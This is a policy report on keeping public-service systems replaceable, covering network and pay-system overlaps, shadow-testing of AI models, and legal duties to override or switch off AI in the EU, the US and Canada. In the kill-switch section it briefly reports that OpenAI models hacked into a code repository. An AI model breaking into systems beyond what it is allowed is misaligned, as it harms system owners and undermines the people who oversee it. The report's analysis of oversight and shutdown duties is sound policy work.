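Airwave is the radio network that connects police, fire and ambulance crews in Great Britain with their control rooms. In 2015 the Home Office, the interior ministry, hired suppliers to build a replacement, the Emergency Services Network (ESN), that would use a commercial mobile network, cost less and carry data. Neither network is AI, but the 108 emergency services that use Airwave cannot go without radio even briefly, so the Home Office has to keep paying for the old network until the new one is ready.

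The Home Office first expected to switch Airwave off in January 2020. It moved the date to December 2022 and then to December 2026, according to the National Audit Office's *Progress with delivering the Emergency Services Network* (2023). It has since extended Airwave to December 2029, according to the Home Office's *Emergency Services Mobile Communications Programme (ESMCP) Accounting Officer Memorandum* (2026).

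The National Audit Office's *Upgrading emergency service communications* (2016) gives an early estimate of £475 million for a 12-month nationwide delay to the Emergency Services Network. Its *Progress delivering the Emergency Services Network* (2019) reports that the forecast cost of the whole programme had risen by £3.1 billion by 2019, including £1.4 billion to extend Airwave, the existing radio system.

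By March 2023 the Home Office expected to have spent £2.0 billion on ESN, the new emergency services network, and £2.9 billion on Airwave, the old one. Most of the Airwave money was not an extra cost, because the emergency services needed radios anyway. But the delay meant that the government lost the savings it would have made on a cheaper network and had to keep paying for the project. Programme management and integration alone cost £436 million over eight years, or about £55 million a year. The NHS's two-year extension with Palantir is a similar overlap, in which the old system keeps running while the government finds a new one.

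Motorola was supplying essential software for ESN, the new network, when it bought Airwave, the old one, in February 2016. The longer ESN took, the more Motorola would earn from Airwave. In October 2022 the Competition and Markets Authority, the UK competition regulator, provisionally found that this weakened Motorola's incentive to finish ESN. It estimated that Motorola would make about £1.1 billion in excess profit from Airwave between 2020 and 2026. Motorola disagreed with the findings, but it agreed to leave the ESN project in December 2022. The Home Office expected to have paid Motorola £304 million by March 2023, and does not expect to use any of the company's software in the live network. An AI supplier could have the same conflict of interest if an agency asks it to help build the replacement for its own system.

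The emergency services also decide how long the overlap lasts. The Home Office set 1,464 requirements for ESN, which it tests in two stages. ESN must meet minimum standards before the services start using it at scale. The services then decide whether they can rely on it alone, and the Home Office can turn Airwave off only after that. The services have made no binding commitment to move, and each police force will decide for itself. The slowest service could therefore keep Airwave running for everyone, and the two networks have to work together in the meantime.

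The emergency services pay for delays too. Police forces estimated they had spent £125 million on Airwave devices since 2018, according to Police Professional's *Significant costs to emergency services caused by Home Office failures on ESN*. Because of the uncertainty, some services temporarily disbanded the teams they had set up to prepare for the move in 2022.

The Home Office now expects the voice service to be ready by March 2028. That leaves 21 months to move everyone before the Airwave extension runs out, and a one-year delay would leave nine. The government plans to keep Airwave until it can safely shut it down, so a long delay would probably mean another extension. The regulator's cap on Airwave's prices ends in 2029, and the Home Office might have to pay more after that.

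The government's latest estimates show almost no financial saving from finishing ESN. In present values, which count future money as worth less than money today, finishing ESN would cost £9.35 billion up to 2043/44 and staying on Airwave would cost £9.47 billion, according to the Emergency Services Mobile Communications Programme's *2025 Programme Business Case (PBC) Summary* (2026). The £120 million difference is about 1 percent, and the comparison excludes everything spent before April 2025. The case for finishing ESN now depends on £2.9 billion of additional benefits, mostly from emergency calls in places that have no mobile signal today. Another year of Airwave, beyond the delays the estimate already allows for, could easily use up the saving, because the auditors thought in 2023 that running Airwave could cost at least £250 million a year.

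The Home Office could still reasonably keep paying for Airwave, because the old network usually exceeds its target of being available 99.86 percent of the time and people could die if a switch-off failed. The auditors recommended a realistic timetable that did not depend on an arbitrary shutdown date.

### Canada's Phoenix pay system

In 2016 Canada moved 290,000 federal employees from a 40-year-old pay system to Phoenix, with almost no overlap between the two. Phoenix, a commercial product that IBM had customised, calculated pay from fixed rules and was not AI. The government expected to save 70 million Canadian dollars a year, largely by replacing about 1,200 pay advisers' posts in departments with 550 at a new centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018).

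Many of the experienced advisers did not move to Miramichi, so they were gone before the Phoenix software arrived. In July 2015 each adviser there could handle only about 150 employees' files, while the plan assumed 400 once Phoenix was running. At 150 each, the centre would have needed about 1,230 advisers for the 184,000 employees it was due to serve, but it had 460. The government had cut roughly as many posts as the 1,230 needed.

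The project's managers also gave up most of their chances to find out that Phoenix did not work. IBM's price was $274 million and the budget was $155 million, so they dropped or postponed more than 100 functions, including retroactive pay. In June 2015 they cancelled the only pilot because Phoenix had serious defects, and they did not reschedule it because that would have delayed the launch. On 11 February 2016 the consulting firm Gartner recommended starting with a few departments that had simple pay and running the old system in parallel. The auditors found that the managers did not consider this advice. Phoenix went live in 34 departments on 24 February and in the other 67 on 21 April.

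Moving in two groups gave little protection, because the managers had cut the gap between them from seven months to two. The auditors calculated that 30 percent of employees had an error in the pay issued on 6 April, two weeks before the second group moved. A year later, 51 percent had one. The contingency plan was little help, because all but one of its scenarios kept Phoenix running while staff fixed the problem.

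Canada has spent nearly $5 billion since 2017 on the failures, according to PIPSC (2026), a union that represents federal professionals and is seeking damages for employees. If that figure is right, the repairs have cost about 70 times the yearly saving the government expected.

Running both systems at once would have exposed many of the wrong payments while the old one was still paying people correctly. But someone would have had to enter changes in both, and the Miramichi centre already had 23,000 more files than it could handle. Canada would have had to keep many of its advisers to do this work, which would have delayed much of the $70 million saving. A year's delay would still have cost far less than the repairs. Any agency that plans to use its existing staff to run both systems has to decide this before it cuts their posts, whether or not the new system is AI.

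### Testing Phoenix's successor

Canada is replacing Phoenix with another commercial system, Dayforce, and plans to run both until every department has moved. The first three departments are due to move in 2027. In January 2026 the government brought the end date forward from 2034 to March 2031, partly to limit the cost of running two systems, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Modernizing the Pay System* (2026). The auditors warned that this leaves less time to test Dayforce and correct old pay errors.

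In the House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Accounts' *Evidence* (2026), Arianne Reza, the deputy minister responsible, described Canada's Phoenix pay system as a "backstop" during the move to its replacement. When an MP asked what running both systems would cost, Reza said officials were still working it out. The government was already paying for both before any department had moved. In the 2025–26 financial year it spent $252.5 million on software and IT support for its current pay and personnel systems and $255.4 million on testing the replacement, according to the Government of Canada's *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay* (2025).

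From November 2025 the project team compared what Phoenix and Dayforce calculated for the same employees and pay periods. It planned a second round, with more employees, for April to June 2026. The government says the tests helped confirm that Dayforce calculates pay correctly, but its progress report does not give the share of results that matched.

Phoenix is also a poor standard to test against. In 2024–25, 29 percent of employees had an error in their basic pay or in their pay for temporarily doing a more senior job. People entering the wrong data caused roughly two-thirds of the errors that auditors examined. If both systems receive the same wrong start date, they will calculate the same wrong amount, and comparing them will not reveal the error. Denmark's debt collectors had a similar problem when they inherited bad records. To catch data-entry errors, someone has to check a sample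 of the results against the original documents.

### When two AI systems disagree

When Phoenix and Dayforce calculate different pay for an employee, an expert can usually look up the pay rules to work out which is right. Many decisions that agencies give to AI are harder to check. Suppose a claimant's former partner stays at her flat three nights a week. One AI treats them as a couple and refuses her claim, and the other pays it. Two experienced caseworkers might disagree too. The agency therefore needs people to judge the disputed cases, and a rule for what happens when they disagree.

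Suppose the benefits agency's two AI systems disagree on 5 percent of 16,000 weekly claims, or 800 claims a week. If two caseworkers judge each of these claims separately, and each caseworker judges 20 a week, the work takes 80 caseworkers and costs £300,000 a month. The agency needs all 80 if it wants to settle every disagreement before it replies to claimants. In shadow running, caseworkers could instead judge a random 200 of these claims a week, which would take 20 caseworkers and cost £75,000 a month.

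The judges should not know which system gave which answer, in case they favour the one they are used to. If they prefer the new system's answer in 120 of the 200 claims, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, so a single week's claims would be fairly good evidence that the new system does better on disputed claims. The agency should separately record the cases on which the judges cannot agree, because forcing a verdict would make the result look more certain than it is.

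Two AI systems can also agree and both be wrong, particularly if their developers trained them on similar text. The agency can catch some of these errors at little extra cost by comparing both systems' decisions with those its caseworkers make by hand on 1,000 claims a week.

A language model may also answer the same claim differently on different days. To measure this, the agency can run the old model twice on the same batch. If the two runs differ on 2 percent of claims, some of the 5 percent disagreement with the new model is probably due to chance.

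If either supplier updates its AI model during the overlap, the agency has to repeat at least part of its comparison of the two systems. A supplier can also cut the overlap short by retiring a model. If the contract requires only 60 days' notice, an 18-month overlap could end in its third month, so the notice period has to cover the whole overlap and any delay.

Shadow running is less useful for an AI that only advises staff. If caseworkers never see its suggestions, the agency cannot find out whether they would accept the bad ones. To test that, the agency would have to let a small group of caseworkers use the new system on real claims and check their decisions more closely than usual.

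### When a fast cut-over is safe

Agencies have good reasons to switch quickly. Staff who run two systems have to learn both and keep two sets of records consistent. The agency has to pay the old supplier for every extra month. Users who are happy with the old system may have little reason to leave it, as with Airwave. An overlap can also be impossible, for example when a court orders an agency to stop using its AI at once. It can be wrong when the old system is harming people.

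A rough test is whether

reduction in the chance of failure × cost of failure

is greater than the extra cost of the overlap. Take the £45 million overlap again. If a failed launch would cost £300 million, the overlap pays for itself if it makes failure at least 15 percentage points less likely. If a failed launch would cost only £50 million, the overlap would have to cut the risk by 90 points, so the government should switch quickly and fix the mistakes afterwards.

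Nobody knows these probabilities precisely, and project managers have an incentive to guess low. The managers of Canada's Phoenix pay system had seen serious defects in it and cancelled the pilot anyway. An estimate from someone outside the project would be safer.

Failure usually costs little when the service has few users, mistakes show up within days, and staff can correct them before anyone suffers lasting harm. A small service can move quickly, as the Homes for Ukraine scheme did. Failure also costs less if the agency can restart the old system within the tolerable outage. In the example, keeping the old system on standby without comparing results costs £2 million a month, or £6 million for three months. This is much cheaper than an 18-month overlap, but staff would have to notice a fault within those three months.

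The benefits agency could switch changes of address to the new AI overnight. But for new claims from people with no other income, it should run both systems and have a caseworker settle any difference between their results before it replies.

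## Legal duties to allow override and switch-off

A manager who is short of money can end an overlap early, cut the posts that keep caseworkers in practice, or let the licence for a standby model lapse. A legal duty makes these savings harder to make, because a court, an auditor or a union can object to them. Governments have written several such duties for AI since 2019. Some require that officials be able to override an output or switch the system off. Others require an agency to stop using a system that fails certain conditions, such as a safety test, to have a fallback ready, or to plan and try out its exit from the system or supplier.

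Laws often require that staff can override an AI's decisions, but tested plans for switching off or replacing the AI are rare, probably because they cost much more. If caseworkers at the hypothetical benefits agency spent six minutes checking each of the 16,000 claims its AI decides every week, the work would take about 46 staff and cost roughly £2 million a year, compared with £72 million for a full manual service.

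### The European Union's AI Act

The strictest rules in the EU's AI Act cover "high-risk" systems, which include those that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the wording as of July 2026, suppliers must build a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can decide not to use it in a particular case, or "disregard, override or reverse the output". Those people must also be able to interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it "in a safe state". Both requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a supplier can argue that a particular system needs less.

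The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisation must suspend the system if it has reason to think that normal use may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. A public authority may not use a high-risk system missing from the EU's register. But Article 26 leaves each organisation free to decide how to use its own resources for oversight, and neither article requires it to keep the service running after a stop. Article 15 mentions backup plans, but only as one possible way to make a system robust.

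A benefits agency in an EU country could therefore comply with both articles, switch off its system, and have 16,000 undecided claims a week later. A regulator might also force it to stop. Under Article 79, a national regulator that finds a system in breach can order the responsible company or agency to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. The benefits agency would need 12 weeks to train its first group of recruits, nine weeks longer than that deadline allows.

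These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July, partly because the technical standards were late. The rules for high-risk uses such as benefit decisions now start on 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028. Article 26 follows the same timetable, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*.

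A system already in use on the starting date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An agency that launches a benefits system in autumn 2027 could therefore run it for almost three years before the Act requires a stop button. It is unclear whether changing to a newer language model counts as a significant change. If it does, an agency that wants to delay compliance has a reason to keep its old model.

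### International and American guidance

The OECD's AI principles, revised in 2024, call for mechanisms to ensure that AI systems that risk causing undue harm can be "overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely as needed". The principles are not binding, and they do not specify who takes over a system's work after it is removed.

The US standards agency NIST published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. In it, NIST advises organisations to have procedures for "decommissioning and phasing out AI systems safely" (Govern 1.7) and to assign responsibility for switching off systems whose performance is inconsistent with their intended use (Manage 2.4). It also advises them to take account of workable alternatives that do not use AI (Manage 2.1), which is closer to planning a fallback. An organisation that followed all three items would be fairly well prepared for a shutdown,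 but there is no penalty for ignoring them.

### When an agency must cease use

US federal agencies must follow M-25-21, the April 2025 White House memorandum that set the deadline the Justice Department missed. For high-impact AI, it requires practices including testing before launch, impact assessments, human oversight and a way for people to appeal, according to the law firm Hunton. It also calls for a fail-safe where practicable. The missed deadline suggests that the rule is hard to enforce against an agency that wants to keep its tools.

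An agency can also ask its own chief AI officer for a waiver, for example on the ground that meeting a requirement would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". If the benefits agency had to switch its AI off for a month to test it properly, this would stop 16,000 decisions a week, and the agency might well get the waiver. An agency that had kept enough caseworkers could not make this argument. The agencies that most need to prepare for a stop are therefore the most likely to qualify for an exemption. Agencies must publish their waivers and the reasons for them, so outsiders can at least see which agencies rely on this ground.

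The Biden administration's memorandum M-24-10 told agencies to let people opt out of certain AI decisions in favour of a human alternative, where practicable. An agency that offers this has to keep some staff who can do the work. The 2025 memorandum dropped the opt-out requirement.

### Canada's contingency plans

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, is one of the few rules on government AI that require a fallback. Federal departments must complete a questionnaire about each system, including software with fixed rules, and the score determines which of four impact levels applies. At the lower two levels, the system may decide without a person. At the upper two, a person must make the final decision, and the department must have contingency plans or backup arrangements in case the system is unavailable.

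The directive does not set how many cases the backup must handle. The level also depends mainly on how much harm a decision could do, and less on the harm from a stoppage. If a system approves small payments to a million people, each decision may have little impact, but a month without payments would affect all of them.

### New York: from human review to job protection

New York State's *LOADinG Act* (Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-Making in Government), signed by Governor Kathy Hochul in December 2024, originally required state agencies to have meaningful human review when they used automated systems for certain functions, and to prepare impact assessments, according to the newsletter Byte Back. It also protected public employees. The law's main focus later shifted from oversight to jobs.

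Manhattan Institute's *New York's LOADinG Act* describes how the legislature has since rewritten the law three times. Legislators repealed the review and assessment rules in February 2025, restored many of them in December 2025 and repealed them again in February 2026. They repealed both versions before either took effect.

The Manhattan Institute, a think tank that opposes the law, and the teachers' union NYSUT (2025) give different accounts of the February 2025 amendment. NYSUT says it required continued human review. The Manhattan Institute's account is more likely to be right, because NYSUT was writing in support of the next bill, which contained its own human-review rules. The legislature would have had little need for those if the rules were still in force.

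The job protections remained in every revision and now apply to nearly every public employer in the state, including school districts, counties and villages. An employer may not use AI in a way that causes the "discharge, displacement or loss of position" of its staff, or transfer to an AI system "existing duties and functions currently performed by employees". These protections expire on 1 July 2028.

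New York's rule against giving government employees' existing duties to an AI may do more than any other duty in these laws to keep AI removable, although its purpose is to protect jobs. If a benefits office cannot give its caseworkers' existing duties to an AI, the caseworkers stay in practice and the office can switch off whatever AI it has. Unions also have a strong motive to enforce the rule, and a union is more likely to notice a lost job than a claimant is to notice a missing override procedure. The Manhattan Institute found no published disputes under the law so far, though such cases can take a year or more to become public.

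The protection does not cover new work. The original act also barred agencies from giving AI any future duties that employees would ordinarily perform, but legislators removed this ban in February 2025. A service that uses AI from the start may therefore never have had staff who could take it over.

The Manhattan Institute's main objection is that the law harms the public. It cites a study of more than 5,000 customer-support agents in which an AI assistant raised productivity by 14 percent, and argues that the law blocks almost any such gain in government. That seems too strong, since an assistant could help caseworkers decide more claims without taking over their duties. But the law would probably prevent the benefits agency from letting AI decide 16,000 claims a week. In effect, New York avoids dependence on AI by giving up much of the automation, which is a serious drawback if claimants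 would otherwise get their money sooner.

### Montana's lost shutdown duty

Montana nearly required a fallback for AI in critical infrastructure, such as power plants and water systems. Senator Daniel Zolnikov introduced the bill, SB 212, in January 2025, mainly to limit government restrictions on computing. The original text of the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) also required an organisation whose facility was wholly or partly under AI control to be able to disable that control and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time". The organisation had to consider the possible disruption before a full shutdown. It also needed a fallback plan for operating without the AI, which it had to review and test every year.

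This short section covered switch-off, fallback and testing, which is more than the EU's much longer articles do. A later version kept the shutdown duty but applied it only to "critical" AI. The version that the Montana Legislature passed has no shutdown duty. The operator only has to write a "reasonable" risk management policy, and only after deploying the system. The policy must consider NIST's framework, an international standard or something similar. A plan that the operator has already written under federal rules is enough.

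Even this weaker duty has many exceptions. It covers only AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in, a "consequential decision", which the law does not define. It excludes systems for narrow procedural tasks and preparatory work. The law requires operators only to consider NIST's advice, which includes planning how to deactivate their AI.

Governor Greg Gianforte signed the bill on 16 April 2025, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025). MultiState, which tracks state legislation, describes the change as a softening but does not explain why it was made. Zolnikov complained at the time that most states were heading in the wrong direction because of "fear-mongering".

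The change may also make it harder for local governments to require off-switches. Under the act, a government restriction on the private use of computing must be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. The original bill listed the ability to shut down AI in critical infrastructure as an example of such an interest. The final law instead lists writing a risk management policy. The list is not exhaustive, so a Montana county could still try to require an off-switch at a private power plant, but it would have a weaker case.

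The shutdown duty did not become law, though people could easily believe it did. Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025) still described the signed bill in January 2026 as one "requiring shutdowns of AI controlled critical infrastructure".

### What other legislatures did next

Other American bills followed Montana's final version more than its first. The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act*, in the version a House committee reported, requires a risk management policy for AI that controls critical infrastructure. It is slightly stricter than Montana's law because the policy must conform to a recognised framework, but it has no shutdown duty. The *Right to Compute Act*, a model bill that the conservative policy group ALEC offers to state legislators, requires neither. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* reports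 that lawmakers in New Hampshire and South Dakota have considered similar bills.

California state senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 1011 in February 2026, after an earlier bill on AI in critical infrastructure had stalled (DiFeliciantonio, 2026, *California lawmaker is trying again on AI in infrastructure*). The bill would have required electricity and gas companies, including public ones, to let qualified staff override automated systems and to have a person approve every output of a high-risk system.

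The California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications (2026) pointed out that the bill's definitions extended the approval rule to devices that cut the power when a line develops a fault, and to valves that shut off gas in an earthquake. Waiting for a person to approve those actions could cause the fires and injuries that the devices are meant to prevent. Override and switch-off duties therefore need an exception for machines that must act faster than a person can.

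One version of California's SB 1011 would have made companies prove that they had enough staff to keep human review from being "rendered nominal by understaffing", according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Amendments then removed this requirement and other detailed rules. Giving the regulator more flexibility could reduce state costs, according to a later legislative analysis. The bill went to the inactive file on 28 May 2026 at McNerney's own request (LegiScan's *CA SB1011* (2026)).

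The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require large AI developers to be able to shut down their models. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked into a major code repository, according to *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), from Lieu's office. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after a serious incident. The developer could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would remain in effect in the meantime.

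If the bill became law, a benefits agency that rented one of these models could lose it overnight because of an incident elsewhere. The developer would have to notify users "to the extent practicable" after receiving the order. The department would have to consider whether shutdown measures might disrupt critical infrastructure, and whether those measures should include moving dependent work to a backup system. The bill would make sudden shutdowns more likely but would not require the agency to keep a backup, leaving public services to decide how to prepare.

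The binding texts compare as follows:

| Text | Override | Switch-off | Ceasing use | Fallback | Regular tests of the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Yes | Fail-safe, where practicable | Yes, unless waived | No | No |
| Canada's directive | A person decides high-impact cases | No | No | Yes, for high-impact systems | No |
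| New York's current law | No | No | No | Indirectly, by protecting staff | No |
| Montana's bill as introduced | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, yearly |
| Montana's law as enacted | No | No | No | No | No |

### How often officials override

An override duty works only if officials notice wrong outputs and are willing to change them. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviewed 41 such policies and found that people were mostly unable to do the oversight expected of them. Green also argued that the policies help agencies avoid responsibility for adopting flawed systems, because an official is there to take the blame. He proposed requiring agencies to show evidence that their oversight works before they use a system, and to submit that evidence to public review.

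From 2014, Polish job centres used a computer program to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. The program scored questionnaire answers by fixed rules and was not AI. Clerks could override the result but did so in only about 0.6 percent of cases. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish rights group that studied the scheme, reported that clerks lacked time to reconsider results and worried about how their superiors would react.

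A low override rate does not prove that the clerks were failing, though. Suppose a system is wrong in a share e of cases, officials catch a share c of these errors, and they wrongly change a share f of the correct results. Then

override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f.

If the Polish clerks never changed a correct result, the 0.6 percent override rate could mean that the program was wrong in 0.6 percent of cases and the clerks caught every error, or that it was wrong in 5 percent of cases and they caught about one error in eight. Clerks could also have changed results unofficially by entering an answer differently, which the override rate would not include.

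An agency can measure c by planting errors. The benefits agency could add 100 claims with known wrong decisions to its caseworkers' review queue each month. If the caseworkers caught 40 of them, and the AI was wrong in 5 percent of its 16,000 weekly claims, about 480 wrong decisions a week would still reach claimants. None of the duties in the table requires this measurement.

Training may not help much. Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, all already trained in using AI, diagnostic cases with recommendations from a language model. Doctors whose recommendations contained deliberate errors scored 73 percent, compared with 85 percent for those whose recommendations were correct. In a larger experiment on hiring and lending, published by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in 2025, 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany followed recommendations from a discriminatory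 AI as readily as those from a fair one. Neither study tested public officials deciding real cases, but the participants in both were close to the competent and trained overseers that Article 26 requires.

Officials sometimes override AI systems well. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screen reports of child neglect see a risk score from a model trained on past cases. A technical fault once made it show some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. They took the calls themselves and could look up a family's records, so they had their own grounds for disagreeing.

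If that explains the difference, caseworkers need practice deciding claims by hand to override the AI, just as they do to replace it. Those who have not decided a claim by hand for years will probably be poor at spotting the AI's mistakes and slow to take over its work. An official who wants caseworkers to remain able to override the AI therefore has a reason to pay for manual work, even if she never expects to switch the system off.

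Courts may also look at what officials do in practice. EU data protection law restricts decisions that a computer makes alone. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can count as such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A job centre whose clerks rarely change the computer's results could have trouble showing that the clerks make the decisions.

### Does a switch-off duty help?

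A legal duty to allow switch-off does not ensure that the service keeps running afterwards. The British flight-planning failure of August 2023 would not have breached such a duty, because the system halted safely, but NATS lacked an adequate fallback.

A legal duty to allow switch-off may even do harm if nobody tests it. A minister who hears that officials can switch off an AI system at any time may let it handle more cases, which would make the agency more dependent on it. Johannes Walter, a researcher on human oversight quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, complains that too many people see oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about AI once a person is overseeing it.

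The main argument for a legal duty is that it protects funding. If a statute requires fallback capacity, a manager who wants to keep 100 trained caseworkers no longer has to persuade the finance ministry every year. A duty also gives auditors a requirement to check against. American auditors could list the faults in the tax agency's AI inventory because federal rules required the agency to keep one. Even if the law requires only a stop button, officials have to consider what would happen if they pressed it, which many agencies do not do now.

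But the record of the last two years suggests that legislators tend to remove provisions that would force spending. Montana dropped its requirement for a tested fallback, California's bill lost its staffing rule, and the American memorandum lost its opt-out to a human. New York's job protections are the exception, and unions backed them. Claimants who would suffer from a long stoppage are much harder to organise because most do not know they depend on an AI.

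### Exit plans in banking

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. It covers technology services from outside suppliers, which would include a rented AI model. A firm must have an exit strategy for each service that supports a "critical or important" function, and must be able to leave the supplier without disrupting its business, breaking regulations or harming its service to clients.

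DORA also requires the firm to identify alternative suppliers or a way to bring the service in-house, and to plan how to move its data. The firm's exit plans must be comprehensive, documented, "sufficiently tested" and periodically reviewed. The contract must include a transition period in which the old supplier keeps working, like the bridging support in the NHS's contract with Palantir. Firms must keep a register of these contracts, which a regulator can inspect.

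The law has two limits that matter for public services. It leaves room for argument over how much testing is enough, so a firm might try to get by with a paper walk-through. It also allows an exit strategy that only involves moving to another supplier's AI, which would not help if a court banned automated decisions.

### What a public-service version would contain

A public-service version of DORA could start from the tolerable outage. The law would require each agency to set one for every service that relies on AI, and to show that it could survive a stop of a given length without exceeding it. The choice of length then determines most of the cost. For the benefits agency, with its four-week limit and 400 caseworkers, the figures are:

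| Length of stop the agency must survive | Caseworkers needed | Extra cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 weeks | 400 | None |
| 6 weeks | 667 | £12 million |
| 8 weeks | 1,000 | £27 million |
| 10 weeks | 1,200 | £36 million |
| Permanent | 2,000 | £72 million |

Legislators could reasonably set the period for a sudden stop at five or six weeks and let the agency plan to cover longer stops with a standby model from another supplier. The agency would also need a plan to recruit and train people, in case a court ruling stopped both models. The law should exempt services where waiting does little harm.

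Each year the agency would have to run a one-day switch-off drill and a trial export of its data, and report the results. The national auditor should choose the date, because the agency would probably pick a quiet day and call its best caseworkers back from leave.

These duties are harder to enforce against government agencies than against banks. A regulator can fine a bank, but fining a benefits agency takes money from the service the law is trying to protect. Ordering the agency to switch off its AI would cause an outage. A more useful penalty would be to freeze the AI's share of the work. An agency that failed its switch-off test could keep the system running, but it could not move more cases to it or cut more caseworkers until it passed. The auditor could publish whether each agency had passed and keep the details confidential, since details of missing or broken fallbacks would be useful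 to an attacker.

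## What cancelled government systems show about the decision to stop

Governments have stopped automated systems many times, usually without a law requiring them to prepare for it. In 2022, researchers at Cardiff University's Data Justice Lab listed 61 systems that public bodies in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States had paused or cancelled (Redden, Brand and colleagues, *Automating Public Services*).

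### Sixty-one cancelled systems

The researchers asked academics and campaigners in each country for examples, and searched news reports and government documents for more. They then studied 12 of the systems in depth and interviewed 23 people. They stopped collecting cases in September 2020, two years before ChatGPT appeared, and many of the systems on their list followed fixed rules or used simple statistics.

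Agencies stopped 31 of the 61 systems while they were in use and gave up another 12 during development or after a pilot. The other 18 entries are bans or moratoriums, many on facial recognition, and some of the agencies covered may never have used the technology.

Policing and justice account for 32 entries, and welfare and benefits, mostly fraud detection, for 12. Child protection has five, education four and health only one. Nearly three-quarters of the cancellations were in areas where stopping a system mainly means that the state misses an arrest or fails to collect a debt, while public services keep running.

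The researchers also counted the reasons:

| Reason for stopping | Systems |
|---|---|
| The government doubted that the system worked | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical official review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Procurement or ownership problems | 6 |
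| Other | 5 |
| The supplier withdrew the system | 3 |

On average, each system was cancelled for more than two reasons. Nine of the 19 legal actions were votes by city councils to ban a technology. Ten legal challenges had been brought, and eight had succeeded. The study had no category for agencies that stopped using a system because it crossed a limit they had set in advance.

Later counts are hard to compare with this one. The Guardian found in 2020 that 20 British councils had stopped using algorithms for benefit claims and other welfare decisions. *To Build or Not to Build* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) found 91 abandoned systems, 77 of them already deployed, in a public database of AI incidents that had 2,109 entries in October 2025, but companies ran many of these systems. The US federal inventory for 2025 lists about 300 retired uses, but this is not a running total, because the *Guidance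 on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* requires an agency to list each retired use only once.

### How campaigns end a system

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) examines how systems come to be abandoned. The researchers searched three incident databases, consulted experts and chose 40 public and private systems that critics had tried to stop. They built a timeline for each from news reports, court papers and similar documents. Owners had abandoned 24 of the systems and still used the other 16, so the researchers could compare successful campaigns with unsuccessful ones.

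Most of the campaigns went through similar phases, though not always in the same order. People discovered that a system existed or was doing harm, gathered evidence, publicised it and argued with the owner. The owner or a higher authority then decided whether to stop the system, and if so, the owner had to wind it down. In Arkansas, an algorithm cut the hours of home care that disabled people received through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. One of them wrote to the state asking it to turn the algorithm off and go back to human assessors. The state resisted, and the algorithm lasted another three years, until a court invalidated it.

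Most owners who abandoned a system did so by choice. Oregon dropped a tool for screening reports of child neglect two weeks after a critical news story. Court cases took years, and the lawyers who challenged a care algorithm in Idaho spent about 2,000 hours on the case and more than $40,000 on experts.

Johnson and colleagues also found that a system was harder to abandon when other work depended on it. They call this a domino effect. After courts ruled against the care algorithms, officials had to quickly create a new process and train people to assess patients. Abandoning a stand-alone chatbot had no such consequences.

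### What remains after a system stops

Most owners of cancelled systems left past decisions as they were. As far as the researchers could tell, Oregon did not reopen the child-neglect cases it had closed while using its tool. Arkansas paid $460,000 to three people who had sued, and nothing to hundreds of others whose care it had cut. In Idaho, however, a settlement restored people's original care budgets. Suppliers also kept selling products after one customer had dropped them. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, which predicted where crimes would happen, the company behind it renamed itself Geolitica.

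In *AI Debris*, Frimpong (2026) uses the title phrase for whatever remains after a system is withdrawn, such as wrong labels in case files, changed routines and lost skills. One of his examples is a self-learning model that the Dutch tax authority used from 2013 to 2019 to pick out childcare benefit claims as possible fraud. The model rated families with dual nationality as higher risk. A parliamentary inquiry concluded that officials had wrongly accused about 26,000 families. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, but reports that year indicated that fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation.

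Frimpong proposes that before an agency switches a system off, it preserve a record of every decision the system affected. The agency would then review what went wrong, repair the harm, let people contest their results and name someone who stays responsible. The benefits agency would need such a record to find everyone its AI had wrongly refused. If it deleted the logs along with the model, it might have to re-examine every claim.

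### Three cancellations compared

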